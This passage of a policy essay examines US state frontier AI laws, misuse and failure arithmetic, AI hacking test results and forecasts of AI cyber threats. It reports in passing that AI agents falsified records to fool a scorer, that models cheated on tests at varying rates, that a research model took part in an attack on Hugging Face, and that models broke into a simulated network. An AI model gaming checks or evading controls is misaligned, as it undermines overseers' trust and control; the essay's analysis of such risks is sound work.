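For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change a decision about a profitable model, so the American laws depend more on publicity and the risk of lawsuits under other laws.

### What the laws leave out

The state laws address catastrophic risks. The New York bill defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the fraud, fake sexual images and harmful advice that people have suffered falls outside this definition. Even the $6.3 billion Binance theft probably wouldn't qualify, because the definition covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight.

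The laws are also poorly suited to harm during internal testing. Large developers in New York will have to manage the risks of using models internally and send the state a confidential summary every three months. But they will have to publish a report on a model only when outsiders get access to it, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

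Even if the New York law had been in force in July, OpenAI might not have had to report that attack as a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests a billion dollars in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of the agents falsified records to fool a scorer during a test of hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could still argue about whether a scorer is a control and how much the risk had risen.

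The developer of an open-weight model above the threshold has to publish the same documents as the developer of a closed one, but neither the company nor a state can recall copies of the weights once they are released. Rescorla concludes that managing misuse of open models has to focus on its consequences. In practice, that means measures such as better fraud defences and faster software patching, which work whatever model the attacker used.

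A limit based on computing power also misses smaller models, which may become dangerous as training methods improve. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so these risks may emerge soon.

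Both models and harm cross borders easily. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, wherever the developer is based. But collecting a penalty from a company with no office or assets in the country is much harder, and the state may be unable to act against a person running a downloaded model abroad. The British Columbia case involves a similar difficulty, with a Canadian province trying to hold an American company responsible for what it failed to report.

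### Do the rules favour large companies?

Critics of SB 53 argued that it would hurt the companies least able to bear it. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* reports that the lobbying group Chamber of Progress warned the law could discourage startups. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said it could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies. Anthropic supported the law, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois one, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A sceptic might suspect that these established companies welcomed the laws as a barrier to newcomers.

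The revenue threshold is a fairly strong reply, since a startup with less than $500 million a year in revenue avoids the most expensive duties. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Large developers already published much of what the laws require, which may explain their support better than a wish to keep competitors out. The cost could still matter to a company that has just crossed the threshold, because an audit takes a larger share of its revenue than of OpenAI's.

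Investment figures don't suggest that the law drove the AI industry out of California. AI-related venture capital in the state was $366 billion in 2026, the law's first year, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. Half of that was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, but the money might have been just as concentrated without the law, so the figures can't show whether it hurt smaller companies.

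Another objection is that every state will write different rules. Senator Ted Cruz called such a patchwork "cataclysmic". Levi and colleagues also describe the state laws as a patchwork, but Crowell & Moring think the three states have in effect created a national standard. Crowell & Moring's description seems more accurate for now, because Illinois closely followed the other two states (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company can prepare one framework and use the shortest reporting deadline in all three.

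Congress could still replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require risk plans, incident reports and independent reviews nationwide. A related proposal would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 1, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would also require more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

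## Does the danger grow with capability? Forecasts and results

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only models trained with enormous computing power, and Anthropic tightens its safeguards when a model's test results reach certain thresholds. Both approaches are based on the assumption that more capable systems are more dangerous. Capability clearly matters, since a model that can't write working code can't do much to help a hacker. But the harm people suffer also depends on how many people use a model, what they try to do with it, and how well everyone else has prepared.

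### Four factors in misuse

The expected harm from one kind of misuse is roughly

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times s \times p \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of people with access to a system, $s$ is the share who try to misuse it, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the average damage per success. For simplicity, each person tries once.

A better model mainly raises $p$. The increase is sometimes abrupt, because in a task with many steps, a small gain at each step can greatly improve the chance of completing them all. Capability can also raise the other factors. A model that is cheap and easy to use reaches more people, and some who wouldn't have bothered with a weak tool will try a strong one.

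The numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Newer model | 20,000 | 3% | 600 |
| Newer model, with a safeguard that blocks 80% of attempts | 4,000 | 3% | 120 |

If attempts double and their success rate triples, successes grow sixfold, from 100 with the older model to 600. A safeguard that stops four out of five attempts still leaves 120 successes. It would have to block 83 percent to get back to 100. In general, if successes would otherwise grow by a factor of $g$, a safeguard has to block a share of $1 - 1/g$ to keep harm level, which is 90 percent for tenfold growth and 99 percent for hundredfold growth. Harm can therefore grow even if a safeguard blocks the same share of attempts every year.

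The table also overstates the safeguard's effect, because people can try again. If everyone it stops tries up to two more times, with an independent 20 percent chance of success each time, about 49 percent of all the people who try eventually get through, and the 120 successes become about 293. The people who get through may also be more skilled than those who don't. If so, blocking 80 percent of attempts prevents less than 80 percent of the harm.

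Researchers know least about $s$, because companies can count the accounts they ban but not the people whose intentions they missed. $D$ is also hard to estimate, because a few cases can account for most of the damage, which a count of attacks wouldn't show. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover put the direct cost of one cyberattack in 2025 at about £196 million. Whatever tools those attackers used, that is about as much as 19,600 frauds of £10,000 each.

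### More reliable agents, more failures

Unintended harm is simpler to calculate than harm from misuse because nobody has to intend it. It equals the number of times people use a system multiplied by the failure rate and by the average damage per failure.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people run an agent 1,000 times and it fails 8 percent of the time, or 80 times. A better version fails only 0.8 percent of the time, so people trust it with more work and run it 100,000 times. That produces 800 failures, ten times as many as before, even though the failure rate is one-tenth as high.

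Whether this counts as more danger depends on what people would have done without the agent. Each user is safer than before. If people would have done the same 100,000 jobs themselves and failed 2 percent of the time, the agent has also cut total failures from 2,000 to 800. But if most of those jobs are new, most of the 800 failures are additional.

As agents become more reliable, each failure may do more damage, because people tend to give a reliable agent more access and check its work less often. Agents can also fail together, as hundreds did in the attack on Hugging Face, and a failure rate measured on one agent at a time would not show that.

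### What has grown

AI models' abilities have clearly improved, both on average and at hacking. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. However, the index doesn't measure danger, and a five-point gain could come from better mathematics as easily as from better hacking.

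Models can also work alone for longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, it would reach eight hours by December 2026. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been at least as fast as the trend.

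The most direct evidence on hacking is a test that AISI published on December 1, 2026, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. It told each model to take control of the research department's systems and gave no further help. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time.

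In April, AISI had tested Mythos Preview on what it called a "small, weakly defended network", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI had planned to use the Zero Energy test for several months. But its head, Henry de Zoete, said the models got through it the first time AISI tested them (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). If every new model passes a test, the test can't show how much better the next one is.

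Costs fell as well:

| Model | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

$10,000 would pay for 23 such runs at the older model's price and 59 at the newer model's. TRT Haber reports a time of 5 hours and 18 minutes and a cost of $50, presumably for the fastest run. Few human teams would work for that price, so attackers may now use agents against targets that were never worth an expert's time.

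The test overstates the danger to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and one of the usual Windows protections was turned off for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with a bigger budget, better software around them or a person guiding them. The test did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

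### Why the strongest model isn't always the most dangerous

Gray Swan's cheating rates suggest that danger does not simply rise with capability. GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8 percent) and Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1 percent) are roughly tied for first place on Epoch's index, yet they cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) also gives a rate of 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so rates can differ about eightfold even between models from the same company.

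One explanation, which *EvilGenie* suggested, is that better models cheat less only until people set them harder tasks. Another is that the companies with the best models put more work into training them not to cheat, in which case cheating would return if a company stopped doing so. OpenAI's research model was very capable but behaved very badly in July, which counts against the idea that ability alone improves behaviour.

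GPT-6.2 Astra would still produce as many cases of cheating as Gemini 3.8 Flash if it had about 79 times as many chances to cheat, and a difference in use that large is plausible.

Models with similar scores on the index can also differ in how well they do particular kinds of work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, despite their near tie on the index. Using the index to decide which model needs stricter safeguards could easily lead to the wrong choice.

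Safeguards can limit how much of the ability a model shows in tests is available to an attacker. OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter protections against high-risk hacking, with extra checks for users who want wider access. Those protections apply only to OpenAI's model. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as expecting open-weight models with comparable hacking ability during 2027.

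### How earlier forecasts turned out

We can also check the claim that danger follows capability against past forecasts. In the table below, "early" means events came sooner than forecast, and "late" means they came later. The first three forecasts are from the 2018 report on malicious use, the next three from NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024, with a two-year horizon), and the last three from NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

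| Source | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 report | "Expansion of existing threats" | AI-assisted fraud and phishing spread mainly after chatbots became public in late 2022 | Late |
| 2018 report | "Introduction of new threats" | Criminals cloned voices and attacked AI assistants | Borne out |
| 2018 report | "Change to the typical character of threats" | Nobody has good figures on whether attacks became better targeted or harder to trace | Untestable |
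| NCSC, 2024 | AI will "increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" | No official count separates attacks that used AI | Untestable |
| NCSC, 2024 | Advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025" | The first well-documented cases date from mid-2025 | Borne out |
| NCSC, 2024 | "Minimal uplift" or "no uplift" in moving through a network | Claude helped a criminal and a state-linked group do this in 2025 | Early |
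| NCSC, 2025 | AI will shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use | Agents turned newly published repairs into attacks | Borne out |
| NCSC, 2025 | Tools will "expand access to AI-enabled intrusion capability" | A free testing program spread among criminals and spies | Borne out |
| NCSC, 2025 | "Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely to 2027 | Google found automated entry in real use, and models completed a whole break-in in AISI's test | Early in part |

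The verdict on the first forecast is a little harsh, because the 2018 report's five-year limit applied to the technology and not to when the attacks would happen.

In January 2024, NCSC expected AI to help little with moving through a network because it thought advanced hacking with AI would require good training data, money and expertise in both AI and hacking. Only a few states have all of these. But the attackers of 2025 simply opened accounts with a company that had already paid for the training. NCSC partly foresaw this, since it gave a "realistic possibility" that the barriers would matter less as better models spread, and it stated that it was assuming no great breakthrough. Most attackers did behave roughly as it expected, since only 6.5 percent of the accounts Anthropic banned had been used to seek help with moving between computers.

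The judgement on full automation is harder to score. British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale on which "unlikely" means a chance of about 25 to 35 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent and "almost certain" at least 95 percent. A forecaster who gives an event a 30 percent chance isn't necessarily wrong if it happens, since about three in ten such events should. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether the percentages are accurate. People still chose the targets and built the system that Google found, and AISI's network had nobody defending it. NCSC's statement that skilled people would have to stay involved therefore looks doubtful but has not clearly been proved wrong.

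The vaguest forecasts are the hardest to disprove. It is hard to imagine evidence that AI had *not* increased the impact of cyberattacks, and the available totals are little help. NCSC counted 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, down from 204 in its previous annual review, although models improved enormously during that year. A change in how the agency rates incidents, or luck, could explain some of the drop, but if harm closely followed capability, we would expect the number to have risen.

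Official statements in November 2026 also appear to conflict. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that officials said on November 3 they had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The statements can both be true, because the attacking agents often used old weaknesses such as forgotten keys. Martin reports that the NCSC attributed much of the rise to free attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. None of these requires the most capable model available.

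Nine judgements are too few to say much about forecasters in general, but the errors changed direction. In 2018, experts expected attackers to adopt AI sooner than they did. From 2024, the NCSC expected attackers to start using AI to carry out whole stages of a break-in later than they did. Between 2018 and 2024, models became useful to people with no knowledge of machine learning.

### The forecast to 2028

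The current official forecast, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. NCSC published it with its annual review on November 3, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In the review, the agency judges it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, such as power or water supply. It considers it equally likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in their cyber operations, and it sees China as the best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

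NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, says AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In the four-factor formula, this means more attempts by much the same people, with a higher chance of success. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, says there could be an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

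The ransomware forecast sounds bolder than it is, because it could come true without AI making much difference to infrastructure as a whole. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. At that pace there would be about 960 in two years. If only one in 500 were a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware (an invented rate), the chance of at least one would be about 85 percent, which is within the "highly likely" range.

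It also needs a definition of "AI-powered". Few people would apply the term to malware because a criminal had a chatbot fix one error in it, but many would if the malware consulted a model while it ran. Russian state hackers used malware that did this in 2025, so on a generous reading the forecast about states may already have come true. According to ITPro, CrowdStrike reported that a group it links to China used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

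TRT Haber reports that an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November left millions of people unable to use many of its online benefit services for at least five days. The government hadn't said who was responsible. TRT Haber doesn't mention ransomware, so the attack isn't yet evidence for the NCSC's specific forecast, but a disruption on that scale comes close to what the agency had in mind.

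After the Zero Energy test, NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. A more useful forecast would state what share and by when, so that outsiders could test it on a random sample of companies, with their permission.

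### Bostrom and the possibility of one fatal invention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the strongest reason to worry about capability even if past harm has been moderate. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

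Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. Human motives also vary so much that at least a few people would choose mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

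Nuclear weapons, for example, require material that is very difficult to produce, which keeps them out of the hands of individuals. Nobody knew in advance that they would be so hard to make, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to make one from common materials.

The arithmetic behind this worry differs from that of fraud. If $N$ people are able to cause a catastrophe and each has an independent chance $q$ of doing so in a given year, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

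$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

Suppose $q$ is one in a million. With 1,000 capable people, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year, and with a million it is about 63 percent. The risk rises because more people have gained access, not because people have become more malicious. A safeguard that stops 80 percent of the million still leaves a risk of about 18 percent a year.

Bostrom also includes accidents. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had misjudged how one of the ingredients would behave. A black ball could be an invention with a similar hidden danger that its makers discover only by using it.

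Nothing generative AI has done so far comes close to a black ball. In the one large laboratory trial, fewer than 7 percent of novices completed the core tasks, whether or not they had AI. But the hypothesis concerns what people will eventually invent, so years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against it. Bostrom thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

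His possible remedies include slowing dangerous research, much stronger global governance, and policing effective enough to stop nearly everyone in time. Such policing could require surveillance of almost everything people do, and he acknowledges how badly a government could abuse it. AI already makes this surveillance cheaper, as Mali's intelligence platform shows, so the remedy would itself be a dangerous use of the technology.

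### Garfinkel and Dafoe on attack and defence

Bostrom's argument is most worrying where defence is impossible. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models to examine who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more. In these models, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later, both for land invasions and for attacks that exploit software flaws.

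A simplified version of the software case shows why. A program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share $x$ of them, independently. Defenders repair everything they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number

$$100 \times x \times (1 - x)$$

The number of flaws that only the attackers know about rises until each side finds half the flaws, and then falls. Once both sides search very thoroughly, hardly any such flaws are left.

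The result depends heavily on the assumption that defenders repair everything they find before attackers use it. If they repair only a share $r$ in time, the last bracket becomes $(1 - rx)$. The table compares perfect repair ($r = 1$) with repairing half in time ($r = 0.5$).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half in time |
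|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better AI eventually makes the program safe if every repair is installed in time, but not if only half are. The danger starts to fall at $x = 1/(2r)$, which is out of reach if $r$, the share of repairs installed in time, is below one half. So two people can agree about how well AI finds flaws and still disagree about who will benefit, because one of them expects organisations to install repairs faster.

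Both shares are probably rising at the moment. Horne said the Linux kernel, a core part of many computer systems, had more than a thousand flaws repaired in one month. In its annual review, the NCSC argued that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own the systems, can change them and can decide what normal behaviour looks like, but added that they could easily waste this advantage. David Chismon expects attackers to gain more in the short term. This is compatible with the NCSC's view, since attackers also gain first and defenders later in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.

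The model doesn't carry over well to other threats. A software company can repair a flaw for all its customers at once, but there is no equivalent fix for a new virus or a convincing phone call in a relative's cloned voice. Defence against these takes vaccines, hospitals, bank procedures and habits, which cost far more per person and improve more slowly.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on the pace of change

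In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of its effects to depend on people and organisations. A company has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide whom to blame for mistakes before it can hand over important work to AI. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers a computer can check and more open-ended ones, which fits Epoch's disappointing results on its own research.

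They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience helps whether or not anyone intended the harm. A tested backup helps a hospital recover from a ransomware attack or from its own AI agent deleting a database. Much of the necessary work is already known, because 88 percent of the serious incidents NCSC recorded at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Britain has set aside £130 million for two projects, less than the direct cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack. Of this, £70 million is for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million is for the first phase of a national network of defensive agents.

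Attackers can often adopt a new tool sooner than defenders can, which weakens the argument. Slow adoption therefore protects people from some harms, such as those caused by an agent with too much access, but exposes them to others.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of the dispute is factual. Bostrom's worry depends on whether a future ability will let small groups cause mass destruction before a defence exists. Garfinkel and Dafoe's more hopeful result depends on how many weaknesses defenders find and fix in time, which companies could measure now. Kapoor and colleagues would be wrong about the pace if new models regularly led to serious harm within weeks of release, even at organisations that had done the basic security work. The NCSC's counts could help test this if the agency recorded which attacks used AI and how old the exploited weaknesses were.

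Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. For example, two policies might cost the same and each save an average of $400 million a year. The first prevents 10,000 frauds a year with an average loss of $40,000, and the second lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.06 percent. People who give special weight to disasters that a society can't recover from will choose the second, while those who care most about identifiable people suffering today will choose the first. The latter may also object that nobody can measure a change of 0.04 percentage points.

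People also disagree about what they would give up for safety, as in the dispute over open weights. Better estimates of $p$ and $D$ can show how much a restriction improves safety, but not how much privacy or independence that improvement is worth.
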